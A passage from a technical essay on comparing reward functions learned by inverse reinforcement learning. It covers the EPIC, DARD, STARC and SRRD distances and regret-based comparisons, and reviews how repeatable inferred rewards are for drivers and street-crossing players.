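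Gleave and colleagues recommend comparing rewards with a coverage distribution that includes a broad range of plausible transitions. The expert's transitions are too narrow because they follow one direct path to the goal, so the comparison can miss a reward that differs from the true one only off that path. It is therefore better to compare inferred rewards using one fixed coverage distribution for all drivers and sessions. If each comparison uses its own drivers' recordings, differences in where people drove get mixed up with differences in what they wanted.

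### Using the real dynamics

EPIC's averages combine every state with every other state. With three actions and 100 combinations of speed and gap, that makes 30,000 transitions, but only 300 of them can happen if each action has one definite result in each state. In the rest, the gap might jump from 50 metres to 5 in two seconds. Real driving data contains nothing like this, so a neural network trained on it gives these transitions arbitrary rewards. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room.

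Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), keeps the structure of EPIC but changes where the averages come from:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · mean R(s′, A, S″) − mean R(s, A, S′) − γ · mean R(S′, A, S″)

Here S′ is a state that can actually follow s, and S″ is one that can actually follow s′. The potentials of all four states cancel, so shaping still has no effect.

One average can still include impossible transitions. Suppose the driver went from 30 to 31 m/s. S′ could be the state after slowing to 29 instead, and S″ the state after speeding up again from 31 to 32. The last term then uses the reward for going from 29 to 32 m/s in a single step, which is impossible but much closer to real driving than a gap that jumps by 45 metres. Wulfe and colleagues found that learned rewards were fairly insensitive to such small departures.

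Skalse and colleagues are more critical of DARD. They show that the DARD distance between two rewards can be positive even when the rewards differ only on impossible transitions. In their example, three states form a loop, every action leads to the next state, and both rewards are zero on every transition that can happen. They also point out that the transformed reward is generally not a shaped version of the original, so it is unclear whether two rewards with the same transformed version always rank policies the same way.

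### STARC: distance zero means the same ordering

Skalse and colleagues' own proposal, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), is a family of distances built in three steps. The first step puts the reward into a canonical form that removes both shaping and redistribution. One way to do this uses the value V(s) of each state under some fixed policy, for example one that picks actions at random:

C(s, a) = mean of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)] over the next states S′ that can really follow

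This quantity is how much better an action is than what the fixed policy would get on average. Averaging over real next states removes redistribution. Shaping cancels because it lowers each state's value by exactly that state's potential.

For the long-gap reward, random choices earn 0.5 per step on average, so both states have a value of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. After shaping, the value is still 5 for a short gap but 15 for a long one. The transition from short to long gives 1 − 5 + 4.5 = 0.5 with the unshaped reward and −8 − 5 + 13.5 = 0.5 with the shaped one.

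The second step divides the canonical reward by its size, which removes differences in scale. A reward that is zero everywhere after the first step stays zero. The third step measures the distance between the two resulting rewards. If size and distance are both Euclidean, opposite rewards are 2 apart and unrelated ones are about 1.41 apart.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards put all policies in the same order. Drivers A and B, who rank all ways of driving identically, therefore have a distance of zero. This condition is stricter than having the same best policy. Two other drivers may both prefer a gap of 40 metres, but when traffic makes that impossible, one prefers 30 and the other 50. Their STARC distance would be positive, even though they could drive identically on an open road.

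All four distances in the table below are designed to ignore shaping and scale. They differ in what else they ignore and in the transitions needed to compute them.

| Distance | Transitions used in the averages | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Every state combined with every other | Shaping, scale |
| DARD | Real next states, plus some nearby impossible ones | Shaping, scale |
| STARC | Real next states only | Shaping, scale, redistribution |
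| SRRD (for sparse data, below) | Mostly transitions that resemble the recorded ones | Shaping, scale |

A STARC distance is calculated for one environment, whereas an EPIC distance is meant to apply in any environment. EPIC can therefore separate two rewards that have the same optimal policy in a particular environment. In a small grid world, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards that have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds but different optimal policies if the agent sometimes slips. The EPIC distance between them was 0.27.

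### When most transitions are missing

The canonical forms cancel shaping exactly only if the averages are complete, but sometimes an analyst has reward values only for the recorded transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, describe a grid of 100 cells, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. An agent that can only step to a neighbouring cell will make fewer than 400 of them, however long it runs.

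In the two-state example, a single missing transition can badly distort the EPIC distance. Suppose the data contain no transition from long to short. The usual sample estimate of EPIC still divides by the full number of transitions, so it counts the missing one as zero. For the shaped long-gap reward, the average for leaving a long gap falls from 6 to 1, and the overall average falls from 1 to −1.5. The three remaining canonical values become 1.75, −1.75 and 3.25, instead of −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The unshaped reward is unaffected because its missing value was already zero. The estimated distance between these two equivalent rewards is then 0.78, which is larger than the distance between unrelated rewards.

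Nyanhongo and colleagues ran a similar test with eight states and 1,000 random shapings of a reward that was 1 everywhere. The canonical value of every transition should be zero, and with complete data it was. With about 33% of transitions missing, its standard deviation was 2.84, and with about 77% missing it was 7.36, more than seven times the original reward.

Their remedy is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD). Like DARD, it averages over states that really follow s and s′, but it replaces DARD's last term with an average over all recorded transitions. The potentials then no longer cancel, so it adds four more terms:

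C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + mean of [γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ contains the states that follow s′, and S₂ those that follow s. S₃ contains all recorded starting states, and S₄ their successors. S₅ and S₆ contain the successors of S₁ and S₂. Each added term starts in one of the sets S₁ to S₄ and cancels that set's leftover potential. The added terms also introduce the potentials of S₅ and S₆, but these cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

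Only the last two terms combine states that may not follow one another. The data are still likely to contain some of the transitions these terms require, because S₁ is part of S₄ and S₂ is part of S₃.

Nyanhongo and colleagues also prove limits on the error from shaping that fails to cancel. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the relative error is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. SRRD's limit is a third of EPIC's, although the proof gives the same limit of 2M for the leftover shaping in all three cases. The relative limits differ because the proof divides by the largest value the canonical reward could take, which grows with the number of terms in the formula. Nyanhongo and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee this order in practice.

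Their simulations are better evidence. They sampled a reward and a shaped copy of it from a 20 × 20 grid and from a task in which a ball avoids moving obstacles. The SRRD distance approached the correct value of zero with less data than the others. When only moves to neighbouring states were possible, coverage stayed below 10% and EPIC did barely better than a plain correlation of the raw rewards. But SRRD's advantage depends on the rewards differing by shaping. When they added random noise of up to five times the largest reward, all the methods performed about equally badly.

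SRRD can still be far from zero when it should be zero. In another test, Nyanhongo and colleagues used IRL to learn a reward from an agent that moved diagonally across a 15 × 15 grid, and compared two shaped samples of it. SRRD gave distances of 0.56 to 0.64 when the samples covered between 11% and 75% of the possible transitions, and about 0.58 when they covered all of them. EPIC and DARD gave 0.63 to 0.70, which is close to the 0.71 expected for unrelated rewards.

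More driving data would not solve this, because the missing transitions never happen. A reward written as a weighted sum of speed and gap avoids the problem, since the analyst can calculate it for any transition, possible or not. Filling in missing values by regression works on the same principle. In Nyanhongo and colleagues' tests, regression helped when the reward was a simple function of the state and action, but not when it was irregular.

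### The noise floor

Even with complete coverage, the distance between two estimates of the same reward will rarely be zero. A distance cannot be negative, so errors can only increase a distance whose true value is zero. The typical distance between two such estimates is the noise floor.

We can calculate the Pearson distance that noise alone produces between two estimates of the same reward. Suppose each estimate's canonical reward is the true one plus independent noise, and the true part accounts for a share r of the variance across transitions. The two estimates then correlate at r, so their distance is √((1 − r)/2). This distance is 0.22 when r is 0.9 and 0.50 when r is 0.5.

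Skalse and colleagues' test on Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target, shows how high the floor on estimated distances can be. They used a STARC distance that runs from 0 to 2 and estimated it by sampling, using a neural network to approximate the state values.

| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|
| The same reward, shaped | 0.90 | 0 |
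| A second, less important target added | 1.26 | not given |
| A random reward | 1.38 | not given |
| The opposite reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimates are in the right order, so they are still useful for ranking, but a researcher who saw only the 0.90 would conclude that the two rewards were substantially different. That estimate is too high, while the estimated distance to the opposite reward is too low. Independent noise would account for both errors, because it weakens correlations of either sign and so pulls every distance towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the first estimate is too high because it sums absolute values, which makes all noise count as positive, but that cannot be the whole explanation because it would not make the second estimate too low.

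Rewards inferred from two different sessions have separate errors, which do not cancel when the rewards are compared. Comparing a reward with itself therefore does not show the smallest distance to expect between sessions. When Gleave and colleagues compared rewards with themselves in their maze, the EPIC distances were below 0.0001 because both sides used the same function.

### A baseline from two halves of the data

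To measure the floor without knowing the true reward, an analyst can split the recording of a single session by driver A into two halves, run the whole IRL procedure on each, and compute the distance between the two results. If A's preferences did not change during the session, the true distance is zero, so any measured distance comes from limited data, the fitting procedure and the estimation of the distance.

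The other comparisons should then also use half-sessions, because a reward inferred from a full session is less noisy. Suppose the average EPIC distances come out like this:

| Half-sessions compared | Distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same driver, same session | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Same driver, a week apart | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Different drivers | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Most of the 0.45 distance, which on its own would suggest poor repeatability, is already present within a single session. Spearman's formula gives a rough correction. If all half-sessions are about equally noisy and their errors are independent, dividing the correlations by 0.68 raises the one across weeks to about 0.88 and the one between drivers to about 0.58. The corresponding distances are 0.25 and 0.46. The driver's reward seems to have changed somewhat over the week, but much less than drivers differ from one another.

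Comparing different drivers is as necessary as the split, because any two drivers can look alike under an EPIC distance, as they can under a profile correlation.

The way the analyst splits the recording also affects the floor. Comparing the first half with the second makes the floor look too high, because the difference includes practice and fatigue as well as noise. Alternating every few seconds can make it look too low, because the same slow lorry may affect both halves and make their errors similar. Alternating blocks of several minutes is a reasonable compromise, and averaging over many different assignments of blocks to halves makes the floor depend less on any one split.

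## Should one compare the rewards or the behaviour they produce?

Distances such as EPIC and STARC compare the values of two reward functions directly. The alternative is to find the behaviour each reward produces and check whether the difference between the rewards lowers the return. For two drivers, D and E, an analyst finds the best policy for each inferred reward and then scores both policies with D's reward. The regret is the score of D's policy minus the score of E's policy.

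### Filling in a regret table

Suppose three drivers can each choose a gap of 20, 40 or 60 metres and hold it for the whole drive. Their inferred rewards give these returns:

| Driver | 20 m | 40 m | 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| E | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| F | 10 | 8 | 0 |

To make regrets comparable between drivers, we divide each regret by the difference between the best and worst return under the same reward. If the car keeps E's 60 metres, D's return falls from 10 to 9, a regret of 10%. If the car keeps D's 40 metres, E's return falls from 10 to 2, a regret of 80%.

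| Reward used for scoring | D's policy | E's policy | F's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| E | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| F | 20% | 100% | 0% |

The table is not symmetric because D hardly minds extra distance, while E strongly dislikes giving it up. A single measure of how much D and E differ cannot express this asymmetry. It matters in practice because it means that a car with one setting for both of them should keep 60 metres.

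The diagonal of this table is zero because each policy is scored with the reward it is optimal for. To check repeatability, the analyst can score the second week's policies with the first week's rewards. The diagonal then gives each driver's regret across the two weeks, and the other cells give the regrets between different drivers. Like a distance, these regrets need a baseline from two halves of one session.

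Ties can also distort the table. If D's return were 10 at both 40 and 60 metres, either gap would be optimal for D, and E's regret would be 80% or 0% depending on which one the analyst's program selected.

### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

If two rewards are close enough, we can limit the regret without computing any policies. Gleave and colleagues prove that, for finite sets of states and actions,

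regret under A's reward ≤ 16 × K × (size of A's reward) / (1 − γ) × EPIC distance

The size is the root mean square of the reward over the coverage distribution. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up the loss over all future steps. K allows for behaviour that the coverage distribution underrepresents. If one of the two best policies makes some transition 50 times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution, K is at least 50.

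The 16 is the product of 2, 2 and 4, which come from separate steps of the proof:

- The EPIC distance is half the root-mean-square difference between the two rewards after canonicalising and rescaling them, which gives a factor of 2.
- Suppose these standardised rewards disagree by at most 1 about the return of either policy. B's reward may then rate A's policy 1 too low and B's policy 1 too high, so B's policy can be up to 2 worse under A's reward.
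- The canonical form has four terms, none of them larger in size than the original reward, so returning to the original units can cost a factor of 4.

The guarantee is weak in practice. In the earlier example with a short and a long gap, where the reward is 1 for ending a step with a long gap, γ is 0.9 and the reward's size is 0.71. With uniform coverage of the four transitions, K is 4, because a driver who always keeps a long gap repeats a single transition. The bound is about 453 times the EPIC distance. But no policy can lose more than 10, so the bound is informative only for distances below 0.022, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.999.

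Skalse and colleagues point out that the first step of the proof also requires the coverage distribution to match the distribution used for EPIC's averages. The two states of a transition are independent in that distribution, but not in recorded driving.

### Limits in both directions

Skalse and colleagues ask for more than an upper limit on the regret of the best policy. Take any two policies such that reward 2 rates the new one at least as highly as the old one. They call a distance sound if switching to the new policy always satisfies

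loss under reward 1 ≤ U × (best return − worst return under reward 1) × distance

Suppose we switch from one policy to another that does at least as well under reward R2. A distance between rewards is sound if the switch loses, under reward R1, at most a constant U times the range of returns possible under R1 times the distance between R1 and R2. U may depend on the environment but not on the rewards. The bound also covers a switch to a policy that an unfinished search has improved only slightly. A distance is complete if, for any two rewards, some such switch loses at least another positive constant, L, times the same range and distance. Every STARC distance is both sound and complete, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case regret.

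A policy can be represented by how often it makes each transition, with later transitions counting for less. Multiplying each frequency by that transition's reward and adding up the results gives the policy's return, so a reward is like a slope across the space of policies, with better policies uphill. If two rewards slope in the same direction, any change in policy that raises the return under one also raises it under the other. If their directions differ by 10 degrees, a change that leaves the first return the same can lower the second, by up to 17% of the drop from an equally large change straight down the second slope. Every STARC distance measures this angle, up to constant factors.

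The lower limit does not apply to the regret table. The table uses only the best policy for each reward, and two rewards with a positive STARC distance can have the same best policy.

### Why EPIC's bound does not limit normalised regret

EPIC is not sound in this sense. This does not contradict its own bound, which is correct but uses the size of the reward, whereas soundness requires a bound that uses the range of returns.

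Suppose tyres grip an icy road half the time. Driver G gets a reward of 1 for braking and −1 for coasting, and driver H gets the opposite. Both also get 10 when the tyres grip and −10 when they slide. Neither driver can affect the grip, so G should always brake and H should always coast. Each driver's best policy is the worst one for the other, so optimising either reward gives 100% regret under the other.

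The shared values for gripping and sliding nevertheless dominate the EPIC comparison. With uniform coverage, the two canonical rewards correlate at 0.98, so the distance is only 0.10. If we raise the shared values from 10 to 100, the distance falls to 0.01 but the regret stays at 100%, so no fixed multiple of the EPIC distance can bound the normalised regret. EPIC's own bound still holds because the reward's size grows as the distance shrinks, keeping their product at 1.

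The proof by Skalse and colleagues uses the same construction and works in every environment. Even where each action has only one possible result, two rewards can share large values for transitions that never happen. Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss should be compared with what the driver could have gained. That is surely right on this road, but EPIC is meant for other roads too. On a road where braking determines whether the tyres grip, G and H would match on what matters most.

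EPIC also gives no lower bound on regret. Gleave and colleagues note that no reward distance can give one in every environment. For example, if a driver's actions have no effect on what happens next and the reward depends only on the situation, every policy earns the same return, so regret is always zero. A second example, from Skalse and colleagues, is a more serious problem for EPIC. Two rewards each reward only one action in one state, the first mostly when the action leads to one outcome and the second mostly when it leads to another. They rank policies identically in every environment, yet their EPIC distance is positive.

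### How closely the distances follow regret

Proofs with unknown constants do not show how well a distance predicts regret in ordinary cases. Skalse and colleagues tested this in 192 random environments with 32 states and four actions. Two random rewards are almost always unrelated, so they also moved from one to the other in 16 steps to get pairs at all degrees of similarity. For each of the 49,152 pairs, they averaged the two normalised regrets. For drivers D and E, this average would be 45%.

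They tried each canonical form with several norms, which measure a reward's size and the difference between rewards. The original EPIC and DARD use the Euclidean norm.

| Canonical form | Correlation with regret, Euclidean norm | Highest correlation with any norms tried |
|---|---|---|
| None (scale removed only) | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| STARC, using state values | 0.856 | 0.873 |

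STARC reached a correlation of 0.873 by adding up absolute values instead of squares. It did better than EPIC's canonical form in 40 of 42 combinations of norms, but the choice of norm also mattered a great deal, and one combination lowered EPIC's correlation to 0.052. The best versions of EPIC and DARD weight each transition by its probability, which brings DARD close to STARC. This weighting also makes EPIC depend on one environment, so EPIC loses its main advantage.

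A correlation of 0.856 means that the distance accounts for about 73% of the variation in regret. I would expect a lower correlation in a repeatability study, because correlations usually fall when the range is narrow. The test included rewards ranging from nearly identical to unrelated, whereas two sessions with one driver should produce only fairly similar ones.

### Where the two comparisons disagree

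A regret table can miss a difference between rewards that shows up only when the dynamics change. The small grid world mentioned earlier has two such rewards, which Gleave and colleagues call Path and Cliff, at an EPIC distance of 0.27. If every move succeeds, the best route under both runs along the middle row, so optimising either reward causes no regret under the other. Once the agent can slip, the best route under Cliff moves to the top row, where the agent takes a penalty of 1 but avoids the risk of a fall with a penalty of 4. Similarly, a study on dry roads could find no regret between two people who would drive very differently on ice.

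Conversely, a reward distance can be small even when the two rewards produce very different behaviour. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for their simulated maze. It equals the true reward except near one spot far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random movement and 0.00005 on an expert's transitions. Both are smaller than the distances for the reward learned from labels, which was a good one. But policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on average, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward.

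The regret bound is consistent with this because Mirage's best policy stays at a place that the coverage distribution hardly includes, which makes K very large. Mixing random and expert movement raised the distance to 0.397. Training a policy exposed the fault because it searches for high rewards, but it would have missed the fault if the search had never reached that place.

The maze also shows why the choice of policy matters. Adversarial IRL trains a reward to score the expert's transitions above the policy's, while training the policy to raise its own score. The resulting policies scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as policies trained on the true reward. When Gleave and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on the two finished rewards, these scored −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards seem to have been reasonable for the original policies' transitions, but not for those a new policy makes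 during training. Comparing demonstrators through the policies from adversarial training therefore only compares imitations of their behaviour, and testing the rewards requires training new policies.

### The cost and errors of finding a policy

For a road with 100 states, a computer can calculate the best policy exactly. Larger problems require reinforcement learning, which is slow. Gleave and colleagues compared five rewards on a simple task where an agent moves along a line. A quick version of EPIC took 17 seconds and a more precise one just under two hours, while training three policies per reward took over four hours. At about 16 minutes per policy and three policies per reward, fifty drivers with two sessions each would need about 82 hours of training, although the runs can be done in parallel.

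The search for the best policy may also fail. Wulfe and colleagues object that comparing trained policies does not separate faults in the reward from faults in the algorithm that optimises it. In the maze, after Gleave and colleagues moved the wall, policies trained on a reward learned from comparisons scored −5.0 by the true reward, while policies trained on the true reward scored lower, at −6.6. The best policy must score at least −5.0, so training on the true reward had not found it.

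A negative cell in a regret table therefore proves that a search failed and supplies a better policy to replace the poor one. Errors that inflate regret are harder to notice. If the search finds a poor policy for E, D's regret from following it may look large even though the two rewards agree.

### Choosing a comparison

The right comparison depends on what a study wants to claim about its drivers.

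| Claim | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| The driver values the same things, whatever the road | EPIC distance with broad coverage |
| The driver ranks all ways of driving on this road in the same way | STARC distance |
| A car set up from last week's reward still suits the driver on this road | Regret |
| It suits the driver on any of ten roads | Largest regret across the ten |

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) use the last approach in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They judge an inferred reward by its policy's greatest loss across a set of environments, measured with the expert's true reward. A repeatability study would have to use the reward inferred from another session in place of the true reward. Adding icy roads to the set would reveal a difference like the one between Path and Cliff.

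Their policies follow the exponential choice rule instead of always taking the best action, and their returns include the bonus for spreading choices out. Each reward then has exactly one optimal policy, which solves the problem of ties. The measure also depends on the scale of the reward.

With such policies, small errors in the reward cause very little loss. Villin and colleagues show that, close to the true reward, the loss grows with the square of the error in the weights, and that errors matter only if they change behaviour in that environment. Driver A from the first example, who looks one step ahead and gives each metre of gap a weight of 0.3, illustrates the quadratic growth. If the inferred weight is 0.7, the loss is about 0.21 per choice, in units where speeding up is worth 0.4 more to A than holding speed. If the inferred weight is 0.5, the error is half as large and the loss is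 0.05, about a quarter as large.

The regret between two sessions can therefore be low even when the weights have changed considerably. This is harmless if a car only has to drive acceptably for its owner, but it is a problem for a study of the weights themselves.

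## How well do rewards found by inverse reinforcement learning repeat?

Psychologists turned to realistic games partly because simpler laboratory tasks had disappointed them. Kim and colleagues note that the parameters researchers fit to laboratory choices correlate weakly with questionnaires and are not very stable from one session to the next. Researchers have since checked rewards inferred from driving and street-crossing games against questionnaires. The four studies of people described below don't settle whether such rewards are stable, because none of them inferred a reward for the same person from two separate records. Such retests are rare in machine learning generally. These four studies, and experiments with artificial agents, instead test easier kinds of repetition.

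### Fitting the same record again

Kim and colleagues repeated the training run and the method. They used two games. In one, 52 people had 30 seconds to move a figure across busy roads, and everyone played the same 40 maps. The other was the highway game, with 47 drivers. Lee, Song and colleagues (2024) had collected the driving data for an earlier analysis, *Bridging the Gap Between Self-Report and Behavioral Laboratory Measures*.

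For each participant, Kim and colleagues used adversarial IRL to train one reward and four policies. The policies share the reward but add it up over different numbers of steps, from 2 to 10 in the crossing game and from 12 to 24 (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) on the highway. Each policy uses its own learned estimate for later steps. After this training, a separate router network learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation. The standard method has a single policy and no such limit on planning.

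The new method was trained three times on each game, each time with a different random seed. The table gives the profile correlations between two rewards for the same participant.

| Rewards compared | Crossing, average | Crossing, lowest participant | Highway, average | Highway, lowest participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method, two runs | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Standard method, two runs | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
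| New method and standard method | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

Every comparison uses the same data, so the considerable disagreement between rewards comes entirely from training and method. If the crossing participants came back a week later and the analyst ran the new method once per session, the two sessions' rewards could hardly correlate above 0.80, even if the participants had not changed. Averaging the rewards from three runs per session would raise this limit to about 0.92.

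Spearman's formula gives a rough estimate of how much the choice of method adds to this noise. On the highway, dividing 0.86 by the square root of 0.87 × 0.83 gives about 1, so the two methods disagree no more than repeated runs of the same method do. In the crossing game the result is 0.91, so the choice of method seems to add some disagreement.

Kim and colleagues also tried a smaller change, giving the new method five planning depths (2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 steps) instead of four. With the same random starting numbers, the rewards from the four-depth and five-depth runs correlated at 0.84. Rewards from two runs with the same depths but different starting numbers had correlated at 0.80. Changing the starting numbers therefore affected the rewards at least as much as changing the depths.

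Rewards can agree this well even when the models differ in how well they predict behaviour. On highway scenarios kept out of the training data, the new method predicted 72% of actions and the standard method 63%. The drivers pressed nothing in 79% of the time steps, so always predicting "no action" would have beaten both methods.

### What the reward correlations leave out

Kim and colleagues correlated the raw rewards, whereas EPIC and STARC first remove shaping. The correlations may therefore be too low or too high. The standard method has a separate shaping term, which accounted for a median of 41% of the variance of the full learned function in one set of crossing runs. They left this term out of the comparison, but the remaining reward can also contain shaping.

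A bigger problem is that Kim and colleagues did not correlate the rewards of different participants. Everyone in the crossing game was trying to reach the top of the same maps. The researchers sorted the situations into ten kinds, by the player's position on or off the road and the distance to the nearest car. On average across participants, the rewards from both methods favoured moving forward over waiting in all ten kinds, in every run. If the rewards of two different participants also correlate at 0.80, the table describes the game more than the players. Checking this would take no new participants or training, because the rewards already exist.

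They also did not check whether participants keep their rank order on any feature of the reward. They checked rank order only for planning depth, where the results were much less stable.

### Planning depth and the training run

They derived two measures of planning depth from the router. Depth variability is how much a participant's inferred depth varies between situations. Depth shift is the difference between a participant's inferred depth near a vehicle and in safer situations.

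On the highway, the depth shift barely repeated. Its rank correlation between runs was 0.17 to 0.28 however long the router trained, and 0.20 in the fit that Kim and colleagues used for their main results. In the crossing game, the correlation was 0.53. Most of the noise in that game seems to come from training the reward and the policies. In a test where the router trained for longer, repeating only its training gave correlations above 0.90 for the depth shift, while repeating everything gave about 0.70.

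To choose how long to train the router, Kim and colleagues first discarded any length at which the router predicted actions worse than an equal mixture of the policies. From the rest, they picked the length at which the depth measures from the three runs agreed best. This choice could not affect the reward correlations, because the rewards were final before the router's training began. But it matters for planning depth, as the results for the crossing game show.

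| Router training steps | Agreement between runs, depth variability | Agreement between runs, depth shift | Typical probability given to the action taken, new maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 22% |
| 500 (chosen) | 0.45 | 0.53 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 11% |

With more training, the runs agree better but their predictions for new maps get worse, probably because of overfitting. A router trained for long enough starts to fit the chance details of one particular record, and since every run uses that record, those details repeat across runs. A second record from the same person would contain different ones, so overfitting can improve agreement between runs but would worsen agreement between sessions. The rule that Kim and colleagues used avoided the worst of this because it first removed training lengths that gave poor predictions.

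The weak repeatability on the highway also affects their psychological result. They averaged each driver's depth shift over the three runs and correlated it with motor impulsivity, the tendency to act without thinking, measured by a questionnaire. The correlation was 0.29, or 0.42 after controlling for the driver's score in the game. If a single run has a repeatability of 0.20, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.43. An observed correlation of 0.42 would then require a true correlation of about 0.65, even if the questionnaire had no error. Links between questionnaires and behavioural tasks are usually weak, so part of the 0.42 is probably due to chance.

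In the crossing game, by contrast, more impulsive participants had a lower depth shift, but the correlation was weak (−0.25 with the score controlled). Kim and colleagues reconcile the two findings by noting that the average participant planned less far ahead near cars when crossing and further ahead when driving. In both games, more impulsive people shifted in the same direction as the average participant, but more strongly. This explanation is plausible, but a second session with the same drivers would be a better test.

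### Identifying agents from new records

The road games lack a comparison between same-agent and different-agent pairs. Nyanhongo and colleagues made one to test SRRD, their distance for sparse data. In each of seven domains, they took several agents with different behaviour and collected separate sets of trajectories from each. They inferred one reward from every set and labelled 70% of the rewards with the agent's identity. They then tried to identify the agent behind each remaining reward by finding the most similar labelled rewards and choosing the most common agent among them. This works only if two rewards from the same agent tend to be closer than rewards from different agents.

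This experiment is the closest of these to a retest because it uses a new record of the same agent. The domains include two simple simulations, three games, a collection of robot manipulation tasks (Robomimic) and the hospital records of emergency and intensive-care patients (MIMIC-IV). Each cell in the table gives the average accuracy over 200 random divisions of the rewards, first for a plain correlation of the raw rewards and then for SRRD.

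| Domain | Maximum-entropy IRL | Adversarial IRL | Preferential-trajectory IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 57% → 70% | 82% → 86% | 82% → 86% |
| Bouncing Balls | 40% → 50% | 41% → 56% | 70% → 72% |
| Drone Combat | 70% → 77% | 90% → 94% | 53% → 78% |
| StarCraft II | 72% → 75% | 75% → 77% | 77% → 80% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 68% → 71% | 68% → 72% | 68% → 70% |
| Robomimic | 82% → 90% | 86% → 92% | 80% → 84% |
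| MIMIC-IV | 58% → 60% | 57% → 63% | 59% → 61% |

The accuracy expected from guessing depends on the number of agents, so the 92% for Robomimic and the 63% for the hospital records are not directly comparable. Comparisons within a row are safer. SRRD was more accurate than the raw correlation in every cell, but by a median of only about 4 percentage points. Raw rewards therefore seem to contain most of the information that identifies an agent, which makes the raw correlations in the road games somewhat less worrying.

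The choice of IRL method often made a bigger difference than the choice of distance. In Bouncing Balls, SRRD identified 50% of the rewards from maximum-entropy IRL and 72% of those from preferential-trajectory IRL, which some of the same researchers had developed earlier. In Drone Combat, adversarial IRL did best by a wide margin. If an analyst finds two people's rewards hard to tell apart, the reason may therefore be that the IRL method was wrong for the task.

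Inferred rewards can identify agents accurately without being correct. A reward equal to the logarithm of each action's probability would identify these agents well, because their policies differ. The experiment compares only distances between rewards, so it does not show whether the trajectories themselves would have identified the agents just as accurately.

An artificial agent with a fixed policy is easy to retest, because its second record differs from its first only by chance. People are harder to retest because they get tired and improve with practice, and what they find rewarding may fluctuate. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) note in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that dopamine signals, which help animals learn from rewards, vary a lot from trial to trial. Their method therefore infers a probability distribution of rewards for each action in each situation, whereas most methods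 infer a single number.

Wu and his co-authors argue that matching average returns is not enough to recover such a distribution. A method that matches only averages can fail to distinguish two distributions with the same average, even if one varies much more. Their method compares the whole distribution of returns instead. If rewards do vary like this, two short records from one animal could produce different average rewards even though nothing lasting had changed. A repeatability study would then need to test whether the distribution stays the same.

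### One reward per person

The remaining studies repeat the inference for new people. Lee and colleagues inferred one reward for each of 47 drivers and asked whether differences between these rewards matched differences in self-reported impulsivity. They report an ICC of 0.72 between the drivers' scores in the first and second halves of the game, but they did not infer separate rewards from the two halves, and they report no second session.

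Their evidence for meaningful differences is mixed. They divided the combinations of speed and distance to the next car into 121 cells and found four in which the inferred reward correlated with impulsivity, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.39. With 47 people and 121 cells, we would expect about two correlations this strong by chance. The result for overtaking is more convincing. When drivers overtook a car within a second of changing lanes, the more impulsive ones had higher inferred rewards between 1.8 and 1.2 seconds before they passed it, with a correlation of 0.46.

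Lee and colleagues then combined several reward measures to predict impulsivity. The predictions correlated with the questionnaire at 0.72, compared with 0.48 for predictions from simple measures such as scores, speeds and crashes. But Lee and colleagues had selected the reward measures for their correlation with the questionnaire in the same 47 people, so 0.72 is almost certainly too high.

A larger study found a weaker relationship. Jeong and Ahn, in *A naturalistic reinforcement learning paradigm for characterizing real-world risky behavior*, inferred one reward for each of 309 people who played the crossing game, 55 in a laboratory in Korea and 254 online in the United States. They fitted a model to 80% of the data to predict self-reported risk-taking and tested it on the rest. Predictions from the rewards correlated with the questionnaire at 0.31, while those from simple measures, such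 as the share of collisions, correlated at 0.22. The game and the questionnaire both differ from those in the driving study, so the drop from 0.72 to 0.31 may have several causes. Jeong and Ahn report no retest either. Their project also supplied the crossing data that Kim and colleagues analysed, so the three studies cover only two games, both from the same laboratory in Seoul.

These correlations are indirect evidence of some repeatability, because pure noise would not correlate with a questionnaire. By the attenuation formula, a correlation of 0.46 implies a reliability of at least 0.21, and one of 0.31 implies at least 0.09. The actual reliabilities could be much higher, but both minimums are low. The first is also uncertain, because with only 47 people the true correlation could easily be as low as 0.20, which would lower the minimum to 0.04.

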